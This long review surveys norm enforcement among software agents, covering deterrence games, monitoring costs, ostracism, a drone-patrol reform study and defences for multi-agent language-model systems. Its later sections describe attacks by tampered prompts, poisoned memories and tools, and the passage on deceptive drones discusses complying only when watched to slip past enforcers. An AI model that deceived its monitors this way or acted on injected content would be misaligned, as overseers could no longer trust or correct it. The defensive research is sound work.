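Evidence from outside the laboratory is inconclusive. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found the existing studies too weak to confirm that penalties deter. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies could not show that higher punishment reduces crime. These findings fit the inspection game, but they would also fit a real deterrent effect that is hard to measure, for instance because governments raise penalties when crime is rising.

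Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner test because the experimenter sets the penalty. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two such experiments and concludes that punishment deters crime because people think only a few steps ahead. Someone who sees a higher fine may decide to offend less without reasoning that inspectors will expect this and inspect less. Agents that are better at strategic reasoning than people might therefore respond less to a higher fine.

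*A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver* advises players not to rely on the equilibrium because it took so long to appear in simulation. A warehouse that runs for a few weeks might finish before the enforcer learns to enforce less, and so get most of the short-term benefit of a higher fine.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces calculating players with groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. With infinitely large groups, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. The average crime rate over a cycle is exactly the rate in Tsebelis's equilibrium, so the penalty still does not affect it. In a finite group, however, chance can push a cycle so far that the last criminal starts obeying the law. Crime then never returns,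 because there are no criminals left to copy. Chance can also lead the last law-abiding citizen to turn to crime.

One study simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting, and repeated each setting 100,000 times. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large compared with the gain from crime. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain. At penalties in between, crime was likely to take over the whole population.

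The benefit of heavy penalties in this model depends on how its agents copy one another. The chance that an agent switches strategy is the difference in payoff between it and the agent it might copy, divided by the largest possible difference in the game. Suppose that the gain from crime is 4, the penalty is 100, an inspection costs 1 and catching a criminal earns the inspector 4. A punished criminal who meets a better-off, law-abiding citizen is certain to switch. An inspector who has reason to switch does so with a probability of at most about 3%, because the large penalty makes the divisor large. Inspectors are therefore slow to stop inspecting, and the criminals disappear first. Real enforcers would not necessarily become slower to change when the penalty for criminals rises.

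Light penalties work for a different reason. When the penalty is barely larger than the gain from crime, crime remains worthwhile until almost all the inspectors inspect, so the cycles pass close to the point where every inspector inspects. The last idle inspector then starts inspecting by chance, the others have nobody idle to copy, and crime slowly dies out. Both results require agents that never try anything new. A software agent that occasionally entered a false count at random would bring violations back, and an enforcer that occasionally skipped a recheck would reintroduce idleness.

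Ishikawa and Fontanari also examined the case of very few inspectors, who adapt much faster than citizens. The outcome then depends on how common crime is at the start, and neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects it. With an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 4, if more than 25% of citizens begin as criminals, the expected reward for inspecting exceeds its cost, so all the inspectors inspect and crime disappears. If fewer do, the inspectors quickly stop inspecting and all citizens become criminals, so a population that starts with less crime can end up with more of it.

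*Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2010) reaches a related conclusion with another mathematical model, in which inspectors earn rewards for catching offenders. Inspectors who believe that few violations are hidden put less effort into looking. They catch fewer offenders, other agents notice, and violations increase.

In all of these models, inspectors stop inspecting when it no longer benefits them. The owner of an artificial enforcer can instead program it to recheck 21% of the shelves whatever it finds. If a false count gains an agent 2 credits and the fine is 10, a self-interested agent then does best to count honestly every time. A higher fine lets the owner set a lower rate. Tsebelis considered police who settle on a rate in advance, and argued that any rate above the equilibrium would not last because they would want to cut back once nobody was speeding.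 That is a good objection to a police force with a budget to defend, but not to an enforcer whose rate is fixed in its code. The owner may still want to cut back, however, if a month without false counts makes the enforcer seem like a waste of money.

Raising the fine may weaken deterrence if the owner cannot commit to a monitoring rate. In the model in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a harsher expected punishment lowers crime at any given level of monitoring but also shrinks the range of monitoring levels that can be put into practice. The loss of monitoring can outweigh the effect of the harsher punishment.

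### The cost of monitoring

Inspecting at a fixed rate still has a cost. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, assigned costs to detection and punishment and looked for the inspection rate at which the benefits of enforcement cover its costs.

Each norm in their model is an obligation or a prohibition. It specifies the situations in which it applies, the states it requires or forbids, and the sanction. The sanction can take reward from the agent and also move it into a different state, as a tow truck moves a badly parked car. A detection model gives, for every norm and every state, the probability that the system notices a violation. The running cost has two parts:

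- The monitoring cost is due at every time step, even if nobody offends. It depends on the detection probability and on how many agents there are to watch.
- The sanctioning cost is the number of sanctions carried out in that step multiplied by the cost of each.

They tested the model on simulated traffic. Agents enter through gateways and travel one cell at a time along eight lanes to randomly assigned exits. A move fails 1% of the time. Agents know where they are but cannot see the others, so they can get in one another's way. Each lane therefore has an obligatory direction. When the system detects an agent going the wrong way, it turns it round and fines it. The agents know the norms and the detection probability, and plan their routes accordingly.

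Fagundes and colleagues varied the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.13 and ran each simulation for a million steps. The cost of monitoring grew exponentially with both the detection probability and the number of agents, and each sanction cost 0.05 units of reward to carry out. With ten agents on the road, fines covered these costs up to a detection probability of about 0.09, and profit was highest at 0.03.

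These small probabilities apply at every step, so the chance of being caught grows as a violation continues. An agent that wants to travel five cells the wrong way has about a 14% chance of being caught before it finishes if the detection probability is 0.03, and about a 50% chance if it is 0.13. An agent that is turned round also loses time, on top of the fine.

Fagundes and colleagues warn that a detection probability of 0.03 may leave so many coordination problems that the norms no longer serve their purpose. Profit is a poor guide because fines come only from violations. A system that deterred everyone would collect no fines but still have to pay for monitoring, so an owner who maximises profit has a reason to let some agents offend. Profit also leaves out the delays that wrong-way drivers cause everyone else, which a measure of net benefit would include. The researchers recommend seeking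 detection levels at which enforcement can fund itself while coordination problems stay below an acceptable maximum. In a longer companion paper, *Imperfect norm enforcement in stochastic environments* (2014), they measure the efficiency of enforcement by the number of violations instead.

Agents in the traffic simulation are told the detection probability, unlike agents in most real systems. In *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities* (2016), by Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, agents had to learn it from experience. They found violations rewarding when enforcement was lax and less so as it became stricter, so the expected-penalty rule can work even on agents that don't know the formula.

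### Exclusion instead of fines

Fines require an authority that can take credits from an agent. In a network without one, members can refuse to deal with an offender, which then loses the benefits of all its future dealings. An agent that earns 3 credits per exchange and expects to make 50 more exchanges would lose 150 credits if excluded, more than most fines. But an agent about to make its last exchange loses nothing if it is excluded afterwards, so the threat is weakest against agents that plan to leave.

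Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer simulated this kind of exclusion, which they call ostracism, in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2009). Their agents are joined by fixed links, like contacts in a file-sharing network. To deal with a stranger, an agent has to find a path through other agents, any of which can refuse to help. An agent that nobody will help is shut out without any authority deciding to remove it.

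Only the two parties to an exchange see what happened, so news of a violation starts with the victim. The victim can reveal the exchange to the agents on the path that connected the two parties. Both parties have signed the record, and only the agents on that path can verify it, which prevents agents from inventing violations to discredit someone. Because of this limit on who can verify the record, an agent elsewhere in the network finds out only if the offender cheats it directly or uses a path that runs through it.

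All the enforcers in the simulations avoided known violators, and some did more. The violation rate in the table is the number of violations per violator in each round.

| Behaviour | What the enforcer does | Average change in violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Refuses to deal with a known violator | All enforcers did this |
| Blocking | Refuses to let a known violator reach others through it | 3.05 percentage points lower |
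| Protecting | Leaves known violators out when others ask it for partners | 7.37 percentage points lower |
| Informing | Reveals violations against it to the agents on the path | 0.26 percentage points lower |

If every agent behaves in all four ways, a violator can cheat at most once through each of its neighbours, because the neighbour on the path learns of the violation and never helps the violator again. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues give the example of a network of 100 agents, including ten violators, in which every agent has ten neighbours. If agents only avoid known violators, each violator can cheat each of the other 99 agents once, making 990 violations. With all four behaviours, the limit is 100. The proof assumes that news of one violation arrives before the next exchange begins.

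In 552,960 simulations with between 10 and 200 agents, only some agents enforced the norm. Enforcers made up 10, 30 or 50% of the population, and so did violators. The remaining agents obeyed the norm but dealt with anyone and did not report violations. Violations fell as the share of enforcers rose.

Reporting violations had so little effect partly because it also revealed who the enforcers were, and violators in some runs avoided any agent that had made a report. In runs with fewer rounds than agents, reports lowered the violation rate by 1.15 percentage points, since enforcers learned about violators they had not yet met. When there were more rounds than agents, reports raised the rate by 0.40 points, because by then the violators had worked out whom to avoid. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers should share reports only with agents they trust, or only early on.

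The shape of the network mattered for a similar reason. In a tree, each agent has one link towards the top and several downwards, as in a company hierarchy, so agents near the top lie on a large share of the paths between agents and hear most of the news. Trees had been the best structure in the group's earlier simulations, where only enforcers used this information. When violators used it too, trees became the worst, with violation rates about 13 percentage points higher than in the other three kinds of network. Random networks did best, though the differences among those three were less than a point. The group now recommends a tree only if the designer controls every agent that has others below it and makes them all enforce.

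These simulations are better evidence that exclusion removes opportunities to break the norm than that it deters agents from breaking it. The violators broke the norm as often as they could, without weighing gains against losses, so violations fell only because other agents refused to deal with them or help them. Because this effect did not depend on violators choosing to comply, the results should also apply to malicious agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues leave open whether the threat of exclusion would persuade a self-interested agent to comply.

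Exclusion was often incomplete. *Friends No More*, an early version of the work, reported that the network could not always shut a violator out completely, although the number of victims fell substantially. A violator can still reach part of the network if a single neighbour keeps helping it. In the later simulations, at least half of the agents were not enforcers, so violators could easily find partners among them.

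Some violators are also too well placed to exclude. If the only path between two halves of a network runs through one agent, that agent can threaten to cut the halves off from each other if anyone blocks it. A machine in that position can do the same damage by breaking down. A single failure near the top of a tree would disconnect everything below it, so even for sensor networks, where faulty machines cannot dodge enforcers, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues recommend a random network with enough links to provide other routes. The drawback is that every additional neighbour gives a violator one more chance to cheat before the others shut it out.

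## Reforming a malicious agent: the drone patrol experiment

Fines do not deter a malicious agent, and excluding it leaves the group with one fewer worker. In a study published in April 2025, Tamang and Bora tested reform instead. Six simulated drones guarded a zone against intruders. Five responded when an intruder came near, and the sixth ignored it. Tamang and Bora ran the simulation with zero, one and two enforcers.

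In this simulation, if a drone does nothing while an intruder is nearby, an enforcer infers that the drone is malicious and makes it compliant. From then on, the zone has six working guards instead of five.

The warehouse enforcer can recount a shelf at any time, but the patrol enforcer can detect a malicious drone only when an intruder approaches that drone and the enforcer is near enough to see what happens. When no intruder is around, a malicious drone looks the same as a healthy one, so every detection happens when the zone is already under threat.

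Removing the malicious drone would achieve little, because it does its damage by failing to act. Shutting it down would leave the same five working drones. If it attacked the other drones, removing it would at least stop the attacks.

Each run has a limit of 1,200 steps and succeeds if the patrol lasts that long. Tamang and Bora ran each of the three settings 30 times, 90 runs in all.

### The published figures and the log

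Both the published table and the log of individual runs contain results for one enforcer, and they disagree. The figures for two enforcers match.

| Enforcers | Source | Successful runs | Mean steps | Reforms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Published table | 0% | 168 | 0 |
| 1 | Published table | 7.4% | 264 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Log | 3.3% (1 of 30) | about 205 | 0.13 (4 in 30 runs) |
| 2 | Both | 26.7% (8 of 30) | 559 | 0.63 (19 in 30 runs) |

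Tamang and Bora do not explain the mismatch. The 7.4% success rate cannot come from 30 runs, since two successes would be 6.7% and three would be 10%. Two successes in 27 runs would give 7.4%, but leaving out three runs would not explain the mismatch, because the log has only one success. It would not explain the published mean of 264 steps either. The 30 logged runs total about 6,150 steps, so any 27 of them would average at most about 228.

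The published reform rate of 0.20 does not fit 27 runs, because five reforms would round to 0.19 and six to 0.22. Six reforms in 30 runs would give exactly 0.20. The published row may mix results from different batches of runs or contain an error. The log is more reliable because its totals come from individual runs that a reader can count, so the calculations below use it for one enforcer.

The correction makes the first enforcer look weaker and the second look stronger. In the published table, the first enforcer adds 7.4 percentage points to the success rate and the second adds 19.3. In the log, the first adds 3.3 points and the second adds 23.3. Both show increasing returns, but the increase is much steeper in the log.

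### Could the differences be chance?

With 30 runs per setting, a few lucky runs can change a success rate a lot. Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck alone could produce a given difference. For example, one enforcer had 1 success in 30 runs, and two enforcers had 8 in 30. If the second enforcer made no difference, those 9 successes would be scattered at random over the 60 runs, and the chance of at least 8 landing among the runs with two enforcers would be about 1.3%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 2.6%, or a *p*-value of 0.026. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

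| Comparison | Successes | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer against none | 1 of 30 against 0 of 30 | 1.0 |
| Two enforcers against one | 8 of 30 against 1 of 30 | 0.026 |
| Two enforcers against none | 8 of 30 against 0 of 30 | 0.005 |

On this measure, the result with one enforcer was not significantly different from the result with none. One enforcer succeeded in one of 30 runs and would have needed six successes to bring the *p*-value below 0.05. The difference is not significant with the published figure either, because 2 successes in 27 runs against 0 in 30 gives a *p*-value of 0.22. Tamang and Bora conclude that adding enforcers significantly improves safety, which holds for two enforcers but not for one.

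The evidence that two enforcers do better than one is weaker than the evidence that they do better than none. Three comparisons give three chances of a fluke, so a common correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by three, to about 0.017. The comparison of two enforcers with none still passes, but the comparison of two with one does not. The latter would fail even the uncorrected threshold if the published table were correct about the single enforcer, since 8 of 30 against 2 of 27 gives a *p*-value of about 0.08.

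On the other hand, Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared methods of measuring uncertainty on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. They found that intervals based on Fisher's test were wider than necessary, especially in small samples. They studied exams for language models, but a run that succeeds or fails poses the same statistical problem as a question answered rightly or wrongly.

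The usual textbook error bar errs in the opposite direction. It assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for 30 runs, and it shrinks to nothing if every run fails. For the patrol without enforcers, it would put the success rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend an alternative called the Wilson interval. Its 95% ranges for the patrol are:

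- No enforcers: 0 to 11%
- One enforcer: 0.6 to 17%
- Two enforcers: 14 to 44%

The first two ranges overlap almost completely, so a single enforcer might not raise the success rate at all, or might raise it by more than ten points.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. Applied to the log, it gives a probability of about 99% that two enforcers succeed more often than one, but only about 75% that one succeeds more often than none. It also gives a probability of a little over 90% that the second enforcer added more than the first. Increasing returns are therefore likely between zero and two enforcers, though there is still a fair chance that the apparent increase is due to luck.

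More runs would resolve most of this uncertainty with little effort. *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) uses a drone benchmark in which defenders protect a network of 18 drones from malware, and each defender's score is an average over 1,000 runs of up to 500 steps. A success rate of 26.7% would have a Wilson interval of 24 to 29.5% over 1,000 runs, compared with 14 to 44% over 30 runs. If the patrol's true success rate is zero without enforcers and 1 in 30 with one enforcer, about 180 runs of each setting should be enough to detect the difference.

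The evidence on reforms is much stronger. The malicious drone cannot be reformed without an enforcer, so the single enforcer was certainly responsible for all four reforms in its 30 runs. Two enforcers made 19 reforms in 30 runs, more than expected from a pair searching independently. If the second enforcer made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 7,000 experiments. The second enforcer therefore clearly helped to find the malicious drone, though 30 runs leave some doubt about how much this helped the zone.

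### How long the patrol survived

The step counts in the results are survival times. The log does not record when each reform happened, so nobody can calculate the time to resolution from it.

Mean survival time was about 205 steps with one enforcer, compared with 168 for a patrol with none. Nearly all of this 37-step gain came from the one successful run, which lasted 1,200 steps. The other 29 runs averaged about 171 steps.

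With two enforcers, the eight successful runs account for 9,600 of the roughly 16,770 total steps, so the 22 failed runs averaged about 326 steps, nearly twice as long as a patrol without enforcers lasted. Two enforcers seem to have delayed failure even when they did not prevent it. How much of this delay could be luck is unclear without the spread of survival times in each setting.

The mean of 559 steps probably understates how long a patrol with two enforcers could last. Tamang and Bora stopped successful runs at 1,200 steps, and some of those patrols might have lasted far longer. This limit shortened runs only in settings that had successes, so it makes the advantage of two enforcers look smaller than it was.

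A longer limit could make the results look worse. If intruders keep arriving and every patrol eventually fails, fewer patrols would survive 5,000 steps than 1,200, so the success rate would fall even if the enforcers worked just as well. The 26.7% therefore depends on the step limit, and comparing it with a success rate from another simulation would mean little.

### Why reform did not always save the zone

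Two enforcers reformed the malicious drone in 19 of their 30 runs, but the patrol succeeded in only eight of those 19. It failed in all 11 runs in which the drone was never reformed.

A patrol might fail after a reform for at least two reasons. The reform may have come too late, when intruders had already nearly overwhelmed the zone. Or six healthy drones may be too few to hold the zone for 1,200 steps, however early the reform comes. Faster enforcers would help with the first problem but not with the second.

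Thirty runs with six healthy drones from the start would have separated the two explanations, but all 90 runs began with a malicious one. The highest success rate that enforcers could achieve is therefore unknown. If six healthy drones always hold the zone, two enforcers recovered only about a quarter of the success rate lost to the malicious drone. If six healthy drones succeed only 30% of the time, two enforcers undid nearly all the damage, and a third could improve the success rate very little.

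The 19 runs in which two enforcers reformed the malicious drone give a rough estimate of how much a larger team could gain by finding it more often. Eight of the 19 runs (42%) succeeded. If a larger team reformed the drone in every run, but no sooner than two enforcers did in those 19, its success rate would be about 42%. To do better, it would also have to reform the drone earlier. The rise from 27% with two enforcers to 42% would be smaller than the gain from adding the second enforcer, so returns could start to diminish soon after the second enforcer, even if they increased up to that point. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 runs, with a Wilson interval of 23% to 64%.

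Even 42% may be too high, because a longer run also gives the enforcers more time to reform the drone. Suppose that reform has no effect on how long a run lasts, and that out of 100 runs, half fail at step 100 and half at step 400. If the enforcers have a 0.5% chance of reforming the drone at each step, they will reform it in about 20 of the 50 short runs and 43 of the 50 long ones. Runs with a reform will then last just over 300 steps on average, and runs without one about 155. Reform would appear to double survival time even though it had no effect on it.

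Medical researchers call this mistake immortal time bias. Patients must live long enough to receive a treatment, so those who receive it tend to have survived longer already. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* (Yates, Parks and Dodd, 2025) describes a study of patients with a bacterial infection of the blood. Those who had a scan for hidden sites of infection appeared to die at half the rate of those who did not. When the researchers counted the time before each scan as time without one, the difference disappeared.

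Yates and colleagues built a tool that estimates how large the bias could be in a given study. It uses the typical timing of treatments and deaths to simulate 100,000 patients for whom the treatment is useless, then calculates how effective the treatment would still appear. For the scans, the tool estimated that the bias alone could make the death rate look 40% lower. They warn that the risk of bias is greatest when many patients die early. Drone patrols without enforcers also normally fail early, after an average of 168 out of a possible 1,200 steps.

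The problem would be easy to fix if Tamang and Bora had logged the step at which each reform took place. Suppose the enforcers reform the drone at step 300 and the patrol fails at step 500. Counting all 500 steps as "reformed" wrongly attributes to the reform the 300 steps that the patrol survived before it. The run should instead count as 300 steps with a malicious drone and 200 steps without one, followed by a failure. Comparing failures per step before and after reform would then show how much a reform helps.

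A landmark analysis is a simpler alternative. The analyst picks a moment, such as step 200, discards the runs that have already failed and sorts the rest by whether a reform has happened yet. Comparing the two groups' survival from that moment onwards is fairer, but discarding runs is a serious loss when there are only 30. If failures with two enforcers came as early as failures with none, a landmark at step 200 might leave fewer than 20 runs to compare. This method also needs the time of each reform.

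This bias does not affect the comparison between settings, because Tamang and Bora fixed the number of enforcers before each run began. A patrol did not have to survive to get a second enforcer. All 30 patrols of five healthy drones and one malicious drone failed without enforcers, while eight of 30 patrols succeeded with two. Something about the two enforcers most likely caused that difference, even if the link between reform and survival within those 30 runs is inflated.

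Reform is the most likely cause, though it may not be the only one. The enforcers may also have acted as extra guards by getting in the intruders' way or driving them off. No patrol with two enforcers succeeded without a reform, but this does not rule out a guarding effect, because any patrol that lasted 1,200 steps gave the enforcers plenty of time to find the offender. The 29 failed runs with one enforcer are more informative. They lasted hardly any longer than runs with no enforcer, so a single enforcer was apparently not much use as a guard. Replacing each enforcer with an ordinary healthy drone would test this directly, and would also show whether an owner buying one more drone should choose a supervisor or another guard.

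### A switch that always works

In the patrol, an enforcer reforms a malicious drone by changing a setting from "malicious" to "compliant". The change always works, the drone cannot refuse it, and the enforcer does not have to work out what made the drone malicious.

Because the switch never fails, the reform rate measures how often the enforcers detect the malicious drone, not how hard it is to reform. The rate of 0.63 means that two enforcers detected it in 63% of runs. If the switch worked only half the time and the enforcers had one attempt per run, the same detection rate would give a reform rate of about 32%. The success rate would also halve, to about 13%, unless later reforms were less useful.

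A perfect switch also makes false positives almost harmless. An enforcer may mistake a healthy drone for a malicious one, for example because the drone reacts slowly to an intruder, but switching it to compliance changes nothing because it was already compliant. Enforcers can therefore act on weak suspicion. They would have to be far more careful if the switch took a drone out of service for 50 steps, or if the penalty were removal. A second enforcer would then add false alarms as well as detections, so it would help less than it did in Tamang and Bora's experiment.

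The experiment is most relevant to a fleet with a single owner. Even then, the reform may not last. In *Canaries and Whistles*, an attacker has hidden malware in the firmware of all 18 drones through the manufacturer's supply chain, and the drones remain at risk because nobody can replace them quickly. Switching one drone back would help only until the malware took over again, so the enforcers would have to keep checking reformed drones. An agent built on a language model has no single setting to switch, so repairing it means finding and correcting whatever misled it.

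Tamang and Bora acknowledge that their enforcers have limited coverage and a limited ability to deal with deceptive agents. The coverage problem is visible in the results, where a single enforcer missed the malicious drone in at least 26 of 30 runs and two enforcers missed it in 11. More enforcers, or enforcers that can see further, should miss it less often.

Deception is harder to fix by adding enforcers. The malicious drone in the simulation openly does nothing when an intruder is near. A deceptive one could fly towards each intruder slightly too slowly to stop it, or do its duty only when an enforcer was watching. The slow approach would fool even ten enforcers if they all used the same test for inaction. Extra enforcers would help more against a drone that behaves only when watched, because it would have fewer unobserved moments to let an intruder through. If there were enough enforcers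 to watch it all the time, it would have to guard the zone as well as a healthy drone does, and the patrol would have a sixth working guard without having to reform it.

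## Repairing or removing compromised language-model agents

Language-model agents have no switch like the patrol drone's, and a compromised agent may have already spread the harm through its messages by the time an enforcer acts.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight agents discussed a multiple-choice question for three rounds. An attacker had tampered with the instructions of three agents so that they argued for a wrong answer. In the first round, the other five answered correctly, so the right answer won five votes to three. Each agent then read its neighbours' replies before answering again. The wrong answer won the second round seven votes to one and the third eight to none.

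All five honest agents switched to the wrong answer after a single exchange of messages. Some cited a consensus for it, although most of the group had just voted against it. The only correct vote in the second round came from an attacker, which voted for the right answer again while praising the wrong one.

Harm spreads this way because each agent writes its reply from the task and its neighbours' messages:

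reply of agent *i* = language model (task + replies of *i*'s neighbours).

Neighbouring agents read a harmful reply and spread it in their next replies, so stopping the original attackers may come too late. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence against attackers alone with one that also treated infected agents. When infected agents went untreated, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks on agents' memories and 30% higher for attacks through their tools.

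An enforcer could shut out every harmful agent, but the group would lose their skills too. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three agents work out the country where the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first names Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the third places Bloemfontein in South Africa. An attacker then plants in the second agent's memory the false claim that Tolkien was born in England, and the group answers "England". Removing the second agent prevents the wrong answer, but the third agent then has no birthplace to locate, so the group cannot answer at all.

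Removing an agent also breaks its links to other agents. If agents pass messages along a chain, removing one in the middle cuts off the agents after it from those before it.

### Cutting an agent's links

The harshest of the four defences in this section leaves a suspect agent running but stops the others from reading its messages. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, do this in four steps:

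1. A text encoder turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers, or vector. Replies with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. A small neural network combines the agent's vector with the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole group. The result for agent *i* is *z*ᵢ.
3. The system gives each of the *N* agents an anomaly score, *s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) × Σⱼ similarity(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ). The less an agent resembles the group, the higher its score.
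4. The system cuts the links of the three agents with the highest scores, and the others write their next replies without them.

Miao and colleagues trained the network without examples of real attacks. They used normal conversations and added random noise to some of the vectors, so that the network learned to separate odd replies from ordinary ones.

Because the score compares each agent with the group, the method depends on most agents being honest. Suppose that three of eight agents are harmful, and that two replies have a similarity of 0.9 if both come from harmful agents or both from honest ones, and 0.3 otherwise. The harmful agents score −0.54 and the honest ones −0.69, so the system correctly cuts off the three harmful agents, which have the highest scores. If three more agents become infected, the two remaining honest agents score −0.46 and the six harmful ones −0.76, so the system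 would cut off the honest agents first. The check should therefore run right after the first replies, before the agents read one another's messages, as Miao and colleagues propose.

Tests of the method used agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with three compromised agents in each group. Attack success is the share of agents that give a harmful or wrong answer, measured here after three rounds. Averaged over four network shapes, it fell from 42% to 25% for tampered prompts on commonsense questions, from 44% to 15% for tool attacks and from 23% to 8% for poisoned memories. On question-answering tasks, ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks, so even a perfect defence might not reduce the rate to zero.

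The defence slowed the spread but did not reverse it. In groups of 20 agents, attack success rose from 3.5% in the first round to 5.6% in the third, while without a defence it rose from 16% to 30%.

The system also always cut off exactly three agents, the true number of attackers. With one attacker, the same rule would cut off at least two innocent agents, and with five it would miss at least two attackers.

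An earlier link-cutting method, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled examples of attacks. It did better than BlindGuard against the kinds of attack it had been trained on, with attack success averaging 19%, 7% and 4% on the same three tests. But when both methods were trained on prompt attacks and tested on poisoned memories, attack success averaged 15% with G-Safeguard and 9% with BlindGuard.

### Replacing attackers and cleaning infected replies

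Zhou and colleagues designed INFA-Guard, a defence that keeps the network intact. Its detector uses an agent's latest reply, how much that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of the agent's replies so far. Changes between rounds reveal infected agents, because their first answers were good. The detector estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

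The system then checks these estimates against the network. An agent can only catch an infection from a neighbour, so if an agent looks infected but all its neighbours look healthy, either that agent is actually healthy or one of its neighbours is harmful.

What the others read from an agent depends on its diagnosis:

- For an attacker, the system substitutes a healthy agent's reply.
- For an infected agent, a language model removes the harmful content from the reply.
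- For a healthy agent, the reply stays as it is.

The system also overwrites each attacker with a copy of the healthy agent that is least likely to be an attacker, including its model, role, memory and tools. This preserves the links but erases the attacker's old role. In the Tolkien example, if the system classed the second agent as an attacker, it might replace that agent with a copy of the one that names authors, and the group would still have no agent to look up the birthplace.

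Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on randomly linked networks for three rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 59% to 23% on commonsense questions, from 68% to 2% for tool attacks, and from 38% to 6% for poisoned memories. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 79% to 13% on commonsense questions and from 44% to 9% for poisoned memories.

Some groups recovered while the defence was running. The share of tool-attack tasks in which most agents resisted rose from 91.3% in the first round to 98.3% in the third. In groups of 50 agents, attack success fell from 10.2% to 9.2% over three rounds with the defence, but rose from 13.3% to 17.3% without a defence. In groups of 20, it stayed at about 9% with the defence.

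The defence increased the models' input text by 7.2% and their output text by 9.3%. These figures do not include the loss of a specialist role, which matters little when every agent is answering the same question.

### Tracing the harm and replaying the conversation

PropGuard, the defence by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, goes back to where the harm began. It treats each agent in each round as a separate state, so eight agents talking for three rounds produce 24 states. Arrows connect an agent's state to its own next state and to the states of agents that used its message. The repair has five steps:

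1. A quick scoring model rates every state from the agent's reply, and the three most suspicious states become starting points.
2. A small language model, the inspector, moves outwards from each starting point. At every step it reads the messages, memories and tool results of neighbouring states and either adds one to the suspicious set or stops.
3. A second language model decides which of these states are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
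4. The system looks for harmful states that no other harmful state leads into. These are the sources, and it repairs only them, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again.
5. Every agent that the sources could have influenced writes its replies again, in the original order.

The sources are *S* = {*v* ∈ *V*⁺ : deg⁻(*v*) = 0}, where *V*⁺ is the set of harmful states and deg⁻(*v*) is the number of arrows into *v* from other harmful states.

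In the logical-fallacy example, the system repaired the attackers' first replies, which were three of the 24 states. All eight agents then gave the correct answer in every replayed round.

In a second example, the first step went wrong. The attacker had poisoned three agents' memories, but the scoring model gave its highest ratings to three honest agents. The inspector worked back from them to all three poisoned agents. The system also repaired one innocent agent by mistake, but that agent wrote another correct reply. A defence that cuts links would have removed this healthy agent from the group after the same mistake.

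PropGuard reduced attack success in randomly linked networks of GPT-4o-mini agents from 45% to 18% on commonsense questions, from 48% to 7% for tool attacks and from 46% to 8% for poisoned memories. The attacks had three rounds to spread before the repair. Yan, Zhang and colleagues do not count recovery in further rounds, because the system rewrites the rounds that went wrong.

Replay is useful while the agents are only talking, but rewriting the conversation does not undo a payment already sent or a file already deleted. PropGuard also needs a full record of messages, memories and tool results, and it is slower than the simpler defences that cut links. Training the inspector took about ten hours on eight high-end processors.

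### Steering an agent's activations

The mildest response leaves the agent's role, links and memory alone and changes the computation behind its reply. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Xu and colleagues' defence, AcMAS, first records the activations *h* of agents doing normal work. It scales each to length 1 and averages them to get a normal pattern, *μ*. It then measures how far an agent's current activation points away from this pattern:

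*δ* = 1 − ⟨*h*/‖*h*‖, *μ*⟩.

The angle brackets stand for a measure of similarity, so *δ* is near zero for a normal agent. If *δ* exceeds 0.12, the agent writes its reply again while the system moves its activation towards normal:

new *h* = *h* + *λ* × (*μ* − *h*), where *λ* = (*δ* − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), with a maximum of 1.

For example, an agent with a deviation (*δ*) of 0.20 has a correction strength (*λ*) of about 0.35, so its activation moves roughly a third of the way to the normal pattern. When *δ* is 0.35 or above, the normal pattern replaces the activation entirely. Strong corrections could in principle erase information the agent needs for its task, so the system makes weaker ones when the deviation is small.

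Xu and colleagues compared steering with the two link-cutting methods, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. They report the chance that an attack achieves its aim, so their figures are not comparable with the shares of agents above. Across five tests, attacks succeeded 85–91% of the time without a defence, 2–5% with steering, 6–19% with G-Safeguard and 15–33% with BlindGuard.

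Checking an agent adds about 0.2% to the time the agent takes to write a reply, and a correction adds another 12%. But the method needs access to the model's internal computations, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give their customers.

The system can also fail on unfamiliar work. After learning the normal pattern from 100 commonsense conversations, it flagged every healthy agent on a set of tool-using tasks. Adding 200 normal examples of the new work reduced false positives to 16%, and adding 300 reduced them to 7%. Xu and colleagues suggest starting afresh with 50 to 100 examples when the work changes.

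### Repair compared with removal

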